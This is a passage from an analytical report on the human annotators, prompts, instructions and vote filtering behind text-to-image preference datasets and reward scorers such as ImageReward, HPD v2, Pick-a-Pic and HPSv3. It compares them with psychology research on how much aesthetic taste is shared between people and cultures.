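People who applied to be annotators for ImageReward studied examples prepared by the researchers and then took a test. Xu and colleagues measured how often each applicant agreed with the researchers and with the annotators as a group, and rejected those with low scores. One annotator handled each prompt, and an inspector checked the work.

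ImageReward's 466 test prompts came from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than other annotators did. Its accuracy of 65.1% therefore measures how well it predicts the choices of people who judged images somewhat like the researchers.

HPD v2 has the most complete record of its annotators. Wu and colleagues employed 57 contractors, 35 of them full time. Fifty ranked images and seven checked the work. Thirty-two were women and 25 were men. Thirteen were aged 18 to 25, 37 were 25 to 35, and seven were 35 or older. The paper lists 42 as educated to "college" level and eight to "university" level, without explaining the difference. The other seven had less education.

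None of HPD v2's annotators had specialised training in art appreciation, and the HPD v2 paper calls them "average annotators rather than experts in the field". Yet a table in the same paper lists them as "Expert". The ImageReward paper also uses the word throughout, apparently to mean that annotators had passed a test and followed written instructions.

Applicants for HPD v2 ranked 300 sets of images, and the checkers compared these rankings with their own. About 61% of applicants were hired. Wu and colleagues could still hire someone who often disagreed with the checkers if they explained their decisions well, which gave applicants with uncommon tastes a chance that the other papers don't mention.

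The paper is inconsistent about pay. Its checklist gives hourly rates of 20 yuan (just under $3) for annotators and 25 yuan for checkers, but according to its datasheet, the annotators preferred not to disclose their pay. No ethics board reviewed the project.

More seriously, Wu and colleagues did not record who made each choice, so nobody can use HPD v2 to check whether men and women chose differently or whether a few contractors made most of the choices. In HPD v1 and Pick-a-Pic, researchers can group the choices by user but know nothing about the users.

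In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the MHP dataset and used it to train a scorer called MPS. They work at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company with its own image generator, Kolors. They began with a crowdsourced team of 210 and disqualified people whose trial answers differed too much from the majority's. Of the 198 who remained, 170 judged images and 28 checked their work. Three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the results. The paper doesn't report the annotators' ages, sexes, education, pay or nationalities.

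Zhang and colleagues open their paper with the saying that there are a thousand Hamlets in a thousand people's eyes, and Xu and colleagues quote a version of it. Both teams rejected applicants who disagreed too often. This is a reasonable way to remove careless workers, but it also removes attentive people with unusual taste, and neither team reports trying to tell the two groups apart.

Ma and colleagues used paid annotators for the rest of HPDv3 and thank the company Fuxi Youling Crowdsourcing for supplying "a substantial team". They report that 56.13% of the annotators were women and 88.95% were aged 18 to 40. Their occupations included student, freelancer, artist, teacher and engineer. The paper doesn't say how large the team was, what it earned or where its members came from.

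Most annotators in Ma and colleagues' study were young, but the paper reports no measure of their interest in fashion. Its figures therefore don't support its conclusion that this group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

Annotators could join only if they matched the answers of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from a set of 600. A person's chance of passing depends heavily on how often they agree with the artists.

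| Usual agreement with the artists | Chance of matching at least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (random clicking) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

These figures assume that the pairs are equally difficult and that people take the test once. Someone who clicks carelessly almost never passes, but most people who agree with the artists 70% of the time also fail. The test measures attention if most pairs compare a clean image with a visibly broken one, but it selects people who share the artists' taste if most pairs compare two attractive styles. The paper gives no information about the artists apart from their profession.

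Ma and colleagues print two annotation records as examples. Only one of nine annotators in the first, and three of 19 in the second, had a measured "capability score". The paper doesn't explain why the others had no measured score even though every annotator had to pass a test. The fastest answers took about a second.

| Dataset and scorer | Annotators | Number | Recruitment | Demographics published | Nationality published |
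|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 (HPS) | Discord users | 2,659 | None; researchers used existing chat logs | None | No |
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | Web-app users | 4,375 in the training set | Social media | None | No |
| ImageReward | Paid annotators | Not stated | Annotation company; agreement test | Education only | No |
| HPD v2 (HPS v2) | Paid contractors | 57, including 7 checkers | Ranking test; source of applicants not stated | Sex, age, education, full- or part-time work | No |
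| MHP (MPS) | Crowdsourced team | 198, including 28 inspectors | Trial; removal of outliers | None | No |
| HPDv3 (HPSv3), paid part | Crowdsourced team | Not stated | Crowdsourcing company; test set by artists | Sex, age, examples of occupations | No |
| HPDv3 (HPSv3), Midjourney part | Discord users | Not stated | None; researchers used existing choices | None | No |

### Many choices by few people

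A dataset can contain many choices but reflect the tastes of few people. HPD v2's training set contains 645,090 choices from 107,515 rankings of four images, each made by one person. If the 50 labellers shared the work equally, each ranked about 2,150 sets and supplied about 12,900 choices. The 170 MHP annotators judged about 16,200 pairs each on average.

More choices from the same people reduce the effect of random clicking but don't make a small panel more representative. In the earlier example with a glossy and a muted image, the scorer's ranking flipped when group 1, which liked gloss, supplied less than about 43% of the labels. Suppose exactly half the public belongs to group 1, and a developer picks 50 people at random and gives them equal amounts of work. About 16% of the time, the panel will include 21 or fewer people from group 1. The scorer will then rank the muted image first,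 reversing the public's ranking, however many images each person judges.

This would almost never happen with 2,659 people picked at random, but none of these datasets used a random sample. HPD v1 and Pick-a-Pic have many more annotators than HPD v2, but their annotators selected themselves, and adding more users from the same forums would not bring in people who never visit them. The paid teams can also differ from the public, because they are small or of unknown size and all of them went through a test of agreement.

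### Old labels in a new scorer

The published demographics for HPDv3 also cover fewer of the choices used to train its scorer, HPSv3, than they seem to. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on about 1.52 million pairs, more than half of which came from outside the new paid team.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Share | What is known about the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3's paid annotators | 652,000 | 43% | Sex, age, examples of occupations |
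| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | 23% | No demographics |
| HPD v2 | 250,000 | 16% | Sex, age, education |
| Midjourney users | 150,000 | 10% | No demographics |
| ImageReward | 120,000 | 8% | Education only |

Sex and age figures exist for the teams behind about 59% of the training pairs. Another third came from online users about whom the researchers published nothing.

The mixture also gives some people far more influence than others. The 250,000 pairs from HPD v2 average about 5,000 for each of its 50 contracted labellers. The 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic average at most about 80 per user, assuming that the random selection included nearly everyone. One HPD v2 labeller therefore counts for about as much in HPSv3 as 60 Pick-a-Pic users. This imbalance probably results from which datasets were available, and the paper doesn't suggest that anyone intended it.

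Because preference data is reused, the main scorers are also not independent measures of what people like. PickScore and HPSv3 may both give an image a high score partly because of choices made by the same Pick-a-Pic users. A developer who tunes a generator with one scorer and evaluates it with the other may be relying on those users' preferences both times.

### Judgements by other models

A model filtered some of the human choices used in HPSv3. Ma and colleagues put together a hand-picked "golden" set of comparisons and used it to train a filtering model with the same design as HPSv3. They used the filter to select samples from HPD v2, then drew the 250,000 pairs at random from that selection. The paper doesn't say who picked the golden set or what rule the filter applied. If the filter kept the choices it could predict, it would have favoured the HPD v2 contractors who agreed with whoever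 picked the golden set.

Some developers, including the *WeLM-Image* and *Intern Lumina U2* teams, use models' own judgements, though two examples don't show how common the practice is. The people who shaped those judgements may have worked for another company on another task, in which case the developer's own record of annotators would not include them.

When developers do use human annotators, they may say more about the procedure than about the annotators. Zhang and colleagues offer a partial view of Kuaishou's practice, since about 35% of the images in MHP came from the company's own generator and some of the prompts came from its in-house platform for designers. They report the size of the team, the trial and the inspection of 20% of the work, all of which concern the consistency of the labels, but they don't report the annotators' ages.

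### From the annotators to the scores

Even the most detailed of these records doesn't show whether the annotators' taste affected the model's scores. For example, HPD v2's annotation team was mostly under 35, but the reward model trained on its choices would favour young people's taste only if young and old people choose differently between such images and the model learned that difference.

Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 design separately on three of the older datasets and measured how often each version predicted the human choice in each dataset's test set.

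| Trained on | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| HPD v2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |

Each version of the scorer did best on choices from the dataset it was trained on, evidently because it had learned something specific to that dataset. The advantage was largest on Pick-a-Pic, where the version trained on the app's users beat both versions trained on paid annotators by 6.2 percentage points. The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern, because the version trained on ImageReward, by far the smallest of the three datasets, still won on its own test.

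A scorer trained on Pick-a-Pic may do better on the Pick-a-Pic test because it learned the annotators' taste, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, generators and instructions. The scorer has seen more images like those in the test, and that familiarity could give it an advantage even if everyone's taste were the same. Scorers also agreed fairly often with the choices of groups they weren't trained on, so much of what they learned carried over. To separate the effect of taste from that of the images, researchers would need app users and paid annotators to judge the same images under the same instructions.

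## What the datasets themselves contain: prompts, instructions and discarded disagreement

The preference datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and annotators. Researchers can count many of the differences in prompts and instructions without knowing anything about the annotators.

### Prompts for fantasy art

DiffusionDB, the source of ImageReward's prompts and most of HPD v2's, holds about 1.8 million prompts by Stable Diffusion users. Wu and colleagues found that around 15.0% of them name Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, and 28.5% contain "artstation", a portfolio site popular with game and film artists.

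Xu and colleagues tried to spread ImageReward's prompts more evenly, using an algorithm that favoured prompts unlike those already chosen. Even so, 38% of the final 8,878 prompts are mainly about people and 27% about art. Seven of the 12 categories, including food, plants and vehicles, together make up less than 8%.

This skew doesn't bias the scores directly, because annotators compare images made from the same prompt. If the prompt asks for Rutkowski's style, both images attempt it, so the choice doesn't show whether the annotator likes that style. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between the two images' scores. Adding 5 points to every image for one prompt leaves those differences unchanged, so the labels can't determine whether fantasy portraits should outscore botanical drawings. The skew is more likely to affect scores indirectly, because a scorer that has learned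 mostly from fantasy art which details and lighting people prefer may apply the same standards to a botanical drawing.

Pick-a-Pic's prompts are skewed by repetition too, although PickScore's training weights offset much of this. Kirstain and colleagues also found that Pick-a-Pic's users usually preferred images made at a guidance setting of 9 to those made at 3. This setting controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, and high values tend to produce more vivid pictures. Users may have liked the vividness, the closer match to the prompt, or both.

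### What ChatGPT removed from HPD v2's prompts

Wu and colleagues considered DiffusionDB's style words unfair to generators that had never learned them. They also found some prompts contradictory, such as one asking for an image of the goddess Isis that was both a "renaissance oil painting" and "hyper-realist".

Before generating images, they had ChatGPT reduce each DiffusionDB prompt to one sentence and remove anything unrelated to the main content, such as "resolution, sharpness, light, image quality, authors and online platform". ChatGPT cut the two artists' names and the mention of oil painting from the Isis prompt, leaving only a regal depiction of the goddess. It cut Rutkowski and ArtStation from a *Star Wars* prompt but kept the words "digital painting". It also cut the actor Robert Redford from that prompt, though he was arguably part of the content.

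The cleaning made artists' names, platform names and contradictions less common and removed much of the sexual and violent wording. The researchers then filtered out prompts that a detector or DALL·E 2's safety checker flagged. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may have introduced its own biases, though they noticed none.

Cleaning also changed what the labels record. The person who wrote the Isis prompt chose a style, but the cleaned prompt omits it. If one generator then produces an oil painting and another something like a photograph, the annotator's ranking partly reflects which style they prefer. HPD v2 may therefore reflect the prompt writers' taste less, and the annotators' more, than ImageReward does.

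About a quarter of HPD v2's training prompts are captions of everyday photographs and needed no such cleaning. Wu and colleagues note that their sources contain few logos or graphic designs, which people may judge differently from other images.

Ma and colleagues reused HPD v2's prompts for HPDv3 and added real photographs. They first tried selecting the photographs with the LAION predictor but found it strongly biased toward oil paintings, which fits the high scores it gave the Metropolitan Museum's European paintings. They trained a replacement on 20,000 rated images and kept photographs in the top 10% of each category, 57,759 in all. Annotators therefore compared generated images with photographs already filtered by aesthetic score.

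### Sexual content in Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues used a list of forbidden phrases to keep sexual and other unsuitable material out of Pick-a-Pic, but acknowledged that some remained. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examined the images themselves with a method called Concept2Concept, which runs an object detector over them and counts how often two labels, such as "woman" and "hat", occur in the same image.

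They drew ten random samples of 1,000 examples from the training set and kept the image the user preferred in each example, choosing at random when there was a tie. The label "woman" occurred with "naked", "breast" and "lingerie". "Girl" occurred with "young", "naked", "underwear" and "thong", among others.

The researchers then traced some of these images back to their prompts. "Japanese redhead woman" had produced a naked figure and "An asian woman" a sexualised one, although neither prompt mentioned nudity. A filter that checks only a prompt's words would miss such cases. Men and boys also appeared in sexualised images. Other prompts in the dataset were explicit requests for sexual or violent material.

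Abdel Magid and colleagues also found child sexual abuse material. They reported it to the dataset's makers, who took the dataset offline.

The analysis shows that training on these choices could reward sexualised images of women, but it doesn't show that users preferred them, because it covers only the chosen images. If users did prefer them, nudity would be more common among the chosen images than among the rejected ones for the same prompts. If it were equally common in both, the generators would be its main source. The object detector also makes mistakes and cannot recognise overall qualities such as an artist's style.

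There is some evidence that the content of these datasets affects generators. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that tuning on PickScore produced more sexual or otherwise unsuitable images than tuning on HPS v2, even from innocuous prompts. The paper attributes this to the many sexual or otherwise unsuitable prompts in Pick-a-Pic. That is plausible, but the two scorers also learned from different annotators and images.

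Researchers continued to use Pick-a-Pic. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) describes a generator trained partly on the dataset's second version so that it could be compared with earlier methods. The researchers took the prompts for their user study from HPD v2 instead, to limit participants' exposure to unsuitable content.

### What annotators had to judge

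Two people with the same taste could label the same pair differently because they had different instructions.

| Dataset | Basis for the choice | When appearance and prompt match conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | The user's own preference; ties allowed | The user decides |
| ImageReward | Prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness | Fidelity and harmlessness usually come first |
| HPD v2 | Aesthetic appeal, image quality and prompt match | The better-looking, less distorted image wins |
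| HPDv3 | Detail, artistry, aesthetics and prompt match | Annotators weigh everything together |

Pick-a-Pic's users had no criteria to follow. Wu and colleagues asked HPD v2's annotators to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", which combines their own taste with a guess about everyone else's. They were to rely more on the prompt when two images seemed about equally attractive. In one of the examples, the prompt was for a cat with two horns, and the correct ranking puts a clean image of a cat with elf-like ears above a distorted one that fits the prompt better.

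Ma and colleagues asked HPDv3's annotators to consider several qualities and choose the image they preferred, and warned them not to judge only by how well an image matched the prompt. Both HPD datasets therefore give appearance a lot of weight, and scorers trained on them would probably learn to do the same.

ImageReward's annotators had the most detailed rules. They scored each image from 1 to 7 on prompt match, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for faults such as deformed bodies. They then ranked the images, and the system rejected any ranking that contradicted the scores. Body faults affected about 21% of images on average across the prompt categories, so many of the rankings probably reflect which image had the fewest body faults.

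Some of the rules also reflect social norms. Xu and colleagues list a person eating noodles by hand as an error of fidelity, on the grounds that people use utensils. They allowed nudity when the prompt called for art but counted it as a violation in images of real people, noting in their guidance that nudity is often considered inappropriate "especially in the Chinese cultural environment". An ImageReward annotator who liked a nude image might have had to rank it last, whereas a Pick-a-Pic user with the same taste could click on it.

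The documents show what annotators were supposed to do, but not how closely they followed the instructions. Measuring the effect of the wording requires an experiment that changes the instructions and keeps the images the same.

### How often annotators agree

Ten annotators ranked each of the 400 groups of images in HPD v2's test set. On average, two annotators made the same choice 78.1% of the time. Agreement was 65.2% when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which are of similar quality, and 93.1% when they came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator.

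Agreement of 65% is closer to an even split than it sounds, because two people who choose at random agree half the time. If a share p of annotators prefers image A, the chance that two of them agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

If people split in the same proportion on every pair, an agreement rate of 65.2% corresponds to a split of about 78 to 22, and 93.1% to about 96 to 4.

Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2, and conclude that the HPDv3 annotations are more reliable. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% for HPD v2, so the two groups must be using different measures.

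Agreement rates also depend on which images are paired. HPDv3 pairs images from recent generators and selected photographs with images from generators as old as GLIDE, so it probably contains many pairs with an obvious winner. For example, if people agreed on 65% of close pairs and 92% of pairs with an obvious winner, the same people would average 70% agreement if a fifth of the pairs had an obvious winner and 79% if half did.

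HPDv3's entry test could also have raised agreement, because it favoured people who judged images as the professional artists did. The artists' "convergence rate" was only 80%. If that means a typical artist gave the accepted answer 80% of the time, more than a third of the artists would have failed the test. Disagreeing with the accepted answers is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, at least on the test pairs.

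### How a confidence filter treats a split vote

Between nine and 19 people judged each of HPDv3's newly annotated pairs, and Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on those pairs with a confidence above 95%. MizzenAI, the company behind HPSv3, explains on the dataset's web page that confidence depends on the annotators' capabilities, independently of how the votes divided. It gives an example in which 12 people chose one image and seven the other, with a confidence of 99.999%. In one of the paper's examples, 18 of 19 annotators agreed, but the confidence was lower, at 95%.

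These descriptions leave the exact calculation open, but a standard method shows how a divided vote can produce high confidence. Assume that every pair has one right answer and that each annotator independently finds it with probability q. If a people vote for image A and b for image B, the odds that A is right are

(q / (1 − q))^(a − b)

Ma and colleagues report capability scores between 68.0 and 73.5 for a few annotators. If q is 0.68 for everyone, a 12 to 7 vote gives 97.7% confidence, and the pair stays in the dataset. An 11 to 8 vote gives 90.6%, so the filter drops the pair.

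The calculation treats the seven dissenters as mistaken. If they have a different taste, the result exaggerates the majority's preference. In the earlier example of the glossy and muted images, 62% of the pooled choices favoured the glossy one. The table shows what would happen to many such pairs if 19 randomly chosen people judged each pair and the filter required a lead of at least five votes.

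| People choosing glossy | Kept, glossy wins | Kept, muted wins | Dropped | Remaining labels favouring glossy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 18% | 64% | 50% |
| 55% | 32% | 9% | 60% | 78% |
| 62% | 56% | 2% | 42% | 96% |
| 76% | 94% | Under 0.1% | 6% | Nearly 100% |

A 62% majority among the people becomes a 96% majority in the training data, and the score gap rises from 0.49 to about 3.2. Majority voting alone would raise the share to 86%, and the filter, which drops some pairs, raises it to 96%. HPDv3's actual calculation may exaggerate the majority less or more than this, but any method that replaces a split vote with a single winner tends to exaggerate it.

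Such a filter mostly drops pairs with nearly even votes. Some contain two equally good images, and losing them does little harm. Others contain an image that half the people love and half dislike. In AVA, the photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional, so filtering may remove unusual images more often than ordinary ones.

HPSv3 allows for some uncertainty by predicting both an average score and a spread for each image, which Ma and colleagues introduced to cope with inconsistent labels. This improved accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, but only from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3. Developers could treat a wide spread as a warning that an image's score is uncertain, but they couldn't tell from it who likes the image.

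### Carelessness or taste

Filtering out disagreement makes sense if it mostly comes from careless clicks. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on tuning generators, tested this kind of noise by randomly reversing 10% of the preference outcomes during training, which made the generator only slightly worse. But random reversals favour no particular style, so they largely cancel out. The test doesn't cover a minority that consistently prefers muted images, which would push the labels in one direction.

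Xu and colleagues found that even the researchers who built ImageReward, who had every reason to be careful, agreed with one another only 71.2% of the time. They maintain that people can reach a consensus when they have objective criteria, but concede that one reward model cannot represent the variety of human aesthetics and suggest training several.

The pattern in HPD v2 fits both explanations. People might click more randomly when two images are almost equally good, or they might fall back on personal taste once neither image is obviously broken.

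The most direct way to distinguish stable personal taste from random choice is to show people the same pairs again later. Suppose everyone chooses at random, picking the glossy image 62% of the time. Two different people then agree on 53% of pairs, and each person repeats their own choice on 53% too. In the two-group example, different people also agree 53% of the time, but a person repeats their own choice about 76% of the time. People repeating their own choices more often than they agree with others is evidence of stable personal taste.

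*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports a small repeatability test in which one annotator rated some images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and most changes were by a single mark. The researchers concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. If so, some inconsistency comes from annotators' judgment changing as they learn, rather than from carelessness. But with only one annotator, the test cannot compare a person's consistency over time with agreement between people.

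In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs, five designers ranked four images for each prompt. Before training, the researchers found that the rankings agreed more than chance would predict on every criterion. Average agreement could still hide two opposing camps. If there were two camps, some pairs of designers would agree almost completely and others would reverse each other's rankings, while random ranking would leave most pairs somewhere in between.

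Researchers could also check whether dissenting votes come mostly from very fast answers, which would suggest carelessness, or from the same people whenever a glossy image appears, which would suggest taste. The second check needs a record of who made each choice, which HPD v2 lacks. Pick-a-Pic has this record, but its users mostly judged images made from their own prompts, so different users seldom judged the same images.

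## Rating studies: how far taste in images differs between people and countries

Psychologists have run this kind of repeat test for two decades, mostly on photographs and paintings. Their results help show how much the choice of annotators matters. If people mostly like the same images, any careful panel will produce much the same scorer. The more their tastes differ, the more the scores depend on who took part, and the fewer of those people the average describes well.

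### Separating shared taste from personal taste

The method comes from Hönekopp's *Once more* (2006), a study of how much of people's taste in faces is shared. Each person has to rate the same images twice.

Suppose the images in a study average 4 on a 7-point scale, and a picture of a lighthouse averages 5. Ben usually gives marks half a point higher than other people do, so one would expect him to give the lighthouse 5.5. He gives it 2, and a week later he gives it 3. His first mark breaks down as

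2 = 4 + 1 + 0.5 − 3 − 0.5

Ben's mark for the picture is the sum of the overall average, the picture's popularity, his generosity, his dislike of this picture, and chance. His two marks average 2.5, which is 3 points below the 5.5 expected from the first three terms, so the best estimate of his dislike is −3. Each mark differs from the 2.5 average by half a point, which is attributed to chance. Researchers could not have separated his dislike from chance with only one mark.

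They repeat this for every person and image and measure how much each part varies. Variation in popularity represents shared taste, and variation in people's reactions to particular images represents personal taste. The personal share is then

personal / (personal + shared)

This version of the formula leaves out how generously a person rates, because someone who gives every image high marks can still rank the images as other people do. Another version counts that generosity as part of personal taste.

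*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna. The women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. The table gives the results for the half who followed their own taste and omits some small differences between the two sessions.

| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Men's faces |
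|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the image (shared taste) | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| Reactions to particular images (personal taste) | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Generosity | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Chance | 0.653 | 0.480 |
| Personal share | 74% | 36% |
| Personal share, counting generosity | 79% | 44% |

For the paintings, the personal share is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 74%.

These results are easier to compare with preference labels after converting them into choices. If ratings follow a bell curve and the ratings of two people have a correlation of r, the chance that both prefer the same image in a random pair is

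1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Two women's ratings of the paintings had a correlation of about 0.20, while one woman's two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.71. Two women would therefore choose the same painting from a pair about 56% of the time, and one woman would repeat her own choice about 75% of the time. The two-group example with the glossy and muted images gave similar figures, 53% and 76%.

For the faces, the correlations were roughly 0.5 and 0.8, which correspond to 67% and 80% agreement. The ImageReward annotators agreed 65% of the time, which is close to the lower figure. But much of their agreement probably came from noticing deformed bodies or images that didn't match their prompts, so they may have agreed less about taste.

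### Why averages look so reliable

Hönekopp argued that face researchers had overestimated shared taste because they misread a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. It measures how reliable the average rating is, and it rises with the number of raters even if they agree only weakly. With k raters whose ratings have an average correlation of r, it is approximately

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

About 47 women rated the paintings by their own taste. With r at 0.20, the formula gives 0.92, the value Leder and colleagues report. The average rating looks almost perfectly reliable, even though any two of the women had little taste in common.

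*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a similar gap for a standard set of photographs. When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average beauty ratings correlated at 0.976, while the ratings of two individuals correlated at only 0.40 on average.

A dataset's average scores can therefore be very similar in a new sample of raters and still poorly predict what any one person likes. AVA has about 210 votes per photograph, so its averages would have a reliability of 0.98 even if its voters agreed as weakly as the women in Vienna.

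### Faces, landscapes, buildings and art

In three experiments with different faces and raters, Hönekopp found that personal taste mattered about as much as shared taste. Personal taste had a smaller share for faces in Vienna, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately included both attractive and less attractive ones. When images are all about equally attractive, there is less shared taste to measure.

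Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) compared more types of image in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*. According to Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, they found that agreement between people was 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. A higher figure here means more shared taste, unlike the personal shares in the table.

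In another experiment, Vessel and colleagues had the same people judge landscapes and building exteriors. Participants agreed with one another more about the landscapes but were equally consistent with themselves on both, so careless judging doesn't explain the weaker agreement about buildings.

The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), an announcement of the research, describes another task in which people pressed keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen. Agreement was again highest for faces, followed by landscapes. The announcement overstates the result when it says that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. Agreement of 8% means that one person's favourites are almost no guide to another's, not that their tastes are opposite.

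Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree more about faces and landscapes because these matter in similar ways in everyone's daily life. That may be right, but the experiments measured only how much people agreed, not why.

A much larger study supports part of this pattern. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed ratings by 1,547 Australian twins with an average age of 45. Differences between people, including how generously each person rates, accounted for 69% of the variation in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The same calculation on the Vienna data gives about 60% for abstract paintings and 36% for faces. The twins' figures may be higher partly because the researchers excluded people whose repeated ratings were inconsistent.

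Both studies found that personal taste matters most for abstract images. Vessel and colleagues found the most agreement on faces, but Bignardi and colleagues found it on natural scenes, so it is unclear which of the two people agree about more.

The figures also depend on the images and how people rate them. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that the shared part of people's judgments was larger when the faces were more varied, and when people answered yes or no instead of using a longer scale. HPDv3 mixes images from old and new generators, which may have raised agreement in a similar way.

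The personal share also depends on the instructions. Leder and colleagues told the other half of their participants to ignore their own taste and rate the images as people in general would. The share fell from 74% to 68% for the paintings and from 36% to 27% for the faces.

The two halves of the participants ranked the faces in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between their average ratings. For the paintings, the correlation was only 0.64. HPD v2's instructions mixed annotators' own taste with their guesses about other people's, and the two could differ considerably on unusual or abstract images.

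### Taste and demographic groups

Even if taste is largely personal, people of the same age, sex or background might still have similar taste, and twins provide a rough check. Bignardi and colleagues found that the correlation between two people's ratings, averaged across the three types of image, was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Identical twins, who share parents, a childhood home and nearly all their genes, were thus only slightly more alike in taste than unrelated people. The comparison can't show the effect of sex, age or country, because the researchers matched the unrelated pairs for sex and age and all the twins came from an Australian registry.

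In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) looked at demographics more directly, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Higashi trained a model to summarise a person's taste in four numbers from a small sample of their ratings, then tested whether those numbers could predict the person's other ratings and personal characteristics.

One dataset, LAPIS (the Leuven Art Personalized Image Set), contains people's ratings of 11,723 artworks. The 553 raters Higashi analysed differed mainly in how much they liked abstract art compared with figurative art. The raters' profiles accounted for 82% to 85% of the variation in that preference, but didn't indicate a rater's age, sex or interest in art.

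Another dataset contained attractiveness ratings of 102 faces. A profile based on 40 ratings predicted well whether someone preferred men's or women's faces. But when the model used the profile to sort people into four groups by sex and sexual orientation, it was right only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most LAPIS raters leaned towards figurative art and 28% leaned towards abstract art, with preferences varying continuously from strongly figurative to strongly abstract. The two-group example therefore oversimplifies how real people differ, although averaging has the same effect. The LAION predictor gives abstract paintings low scores, which would be a poor match for the tastes of that 28%.

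Higashi found a similar but weaker spread among 175 of the people who had rated AVA photographs for another dataset. Most preferred landscapes and architecture, but 29% leaned towards still lifes and close-ups. The LAION predictor learned mostly from AVA's average ratings, and averaging favours the subjects that most raters prefer.

This evidence has limits. A profile of four numbers could miss small demographic differences, and Higashi worked out his interpretation of the art results after seeing them. Most people in these datasets rated each image only once, so the variation that the profiles fail to predict includes both chance and personal taste.

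### The same artworks in another sample

*XPASS-Vis* (2026) describes a dataset from Japan in which 129 raters, 67.4% of them Japanese and 31.8% Chinese, rated 2,345 of the LAPIS artworks as well as fashion and landscape photographs. Their ratings can be compared with the LAPIS raters' ratings of the same artworks. Higashi predicted the Japanese dataset's artwork ratings in several ways.

| Basis for predicting the Japanese and Chinese raters' marks | Correlation with their actual marks |
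|---|---|
| Average taste of the LAPIS raters | 0.466 |
| Average taste of the Japanese and Chinese raters | 0.473 |
| The Japanese and Chinese raters' average, adjusted for each person | 0.501 to 0.508 |

Using the other sample's average made the prediction worse by only 0.007. Ignoring the individual rater made it worse by about 0.03, and by 0.12 to 0.14 among the LAPIS raters. At least in this comparison, knowing who the rater was helped more than knowing which sample they came from. But the LAPIS model was trained on many more ratings, which could hide some of the difference between the two samples' average tastes.

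Tastes varied more among the LAPIS raters than among the Japanese and Chinese raters. By a stricter measure than the one that gave 28%, 9.6% of LAPIS raters had tastes opposed to their group's average, compared with 3.1% of the Japanese and Chinese raters. Higashi reran the analysis with fewer LAPIS raters and found that sample size didn't explain the difference. He points out that culture, recruitment, age or the rating scale might explain it, and two samples are too few to tell.

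The Japanese and Chinese raters did not agree closely, despite the narrower spread. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *XPASS-Vis* reports 0.24 for art, 0.19 for fashion and 0.23 for landscapes. Agreement on landscapes was no higher than on art, unlike in Vessel and colleagues' study. Much of the disagreement may have come from chance or personal reactions that Higashi's model couldn't predict.

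### Judging how well generated images fit a culture

The comparisons so far used photographs and human-made art. The main international studies of generated images instead test whether a picture represents a country's customs properly. For *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) recruited at least 25 raters in each of ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. The raters had to be citizens who were born in the country and had spent most of their childhood there. They also had to still live there, except in China, where suitable raters were scarce.

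The researchers used GPT-4o to turn statements about customs into prompts, and kept those that most of the local raters approved. The 983 prompts cover greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates. Four generators (FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image) produced 3,637 images. Three raters from the relevant country judged each image.

Raters scored how well the image matched the prompt, including details the prompt didn't mention but a local person would expect, such as a priest or a sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. They also flagged stereotypes, rated the image's quality and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5.

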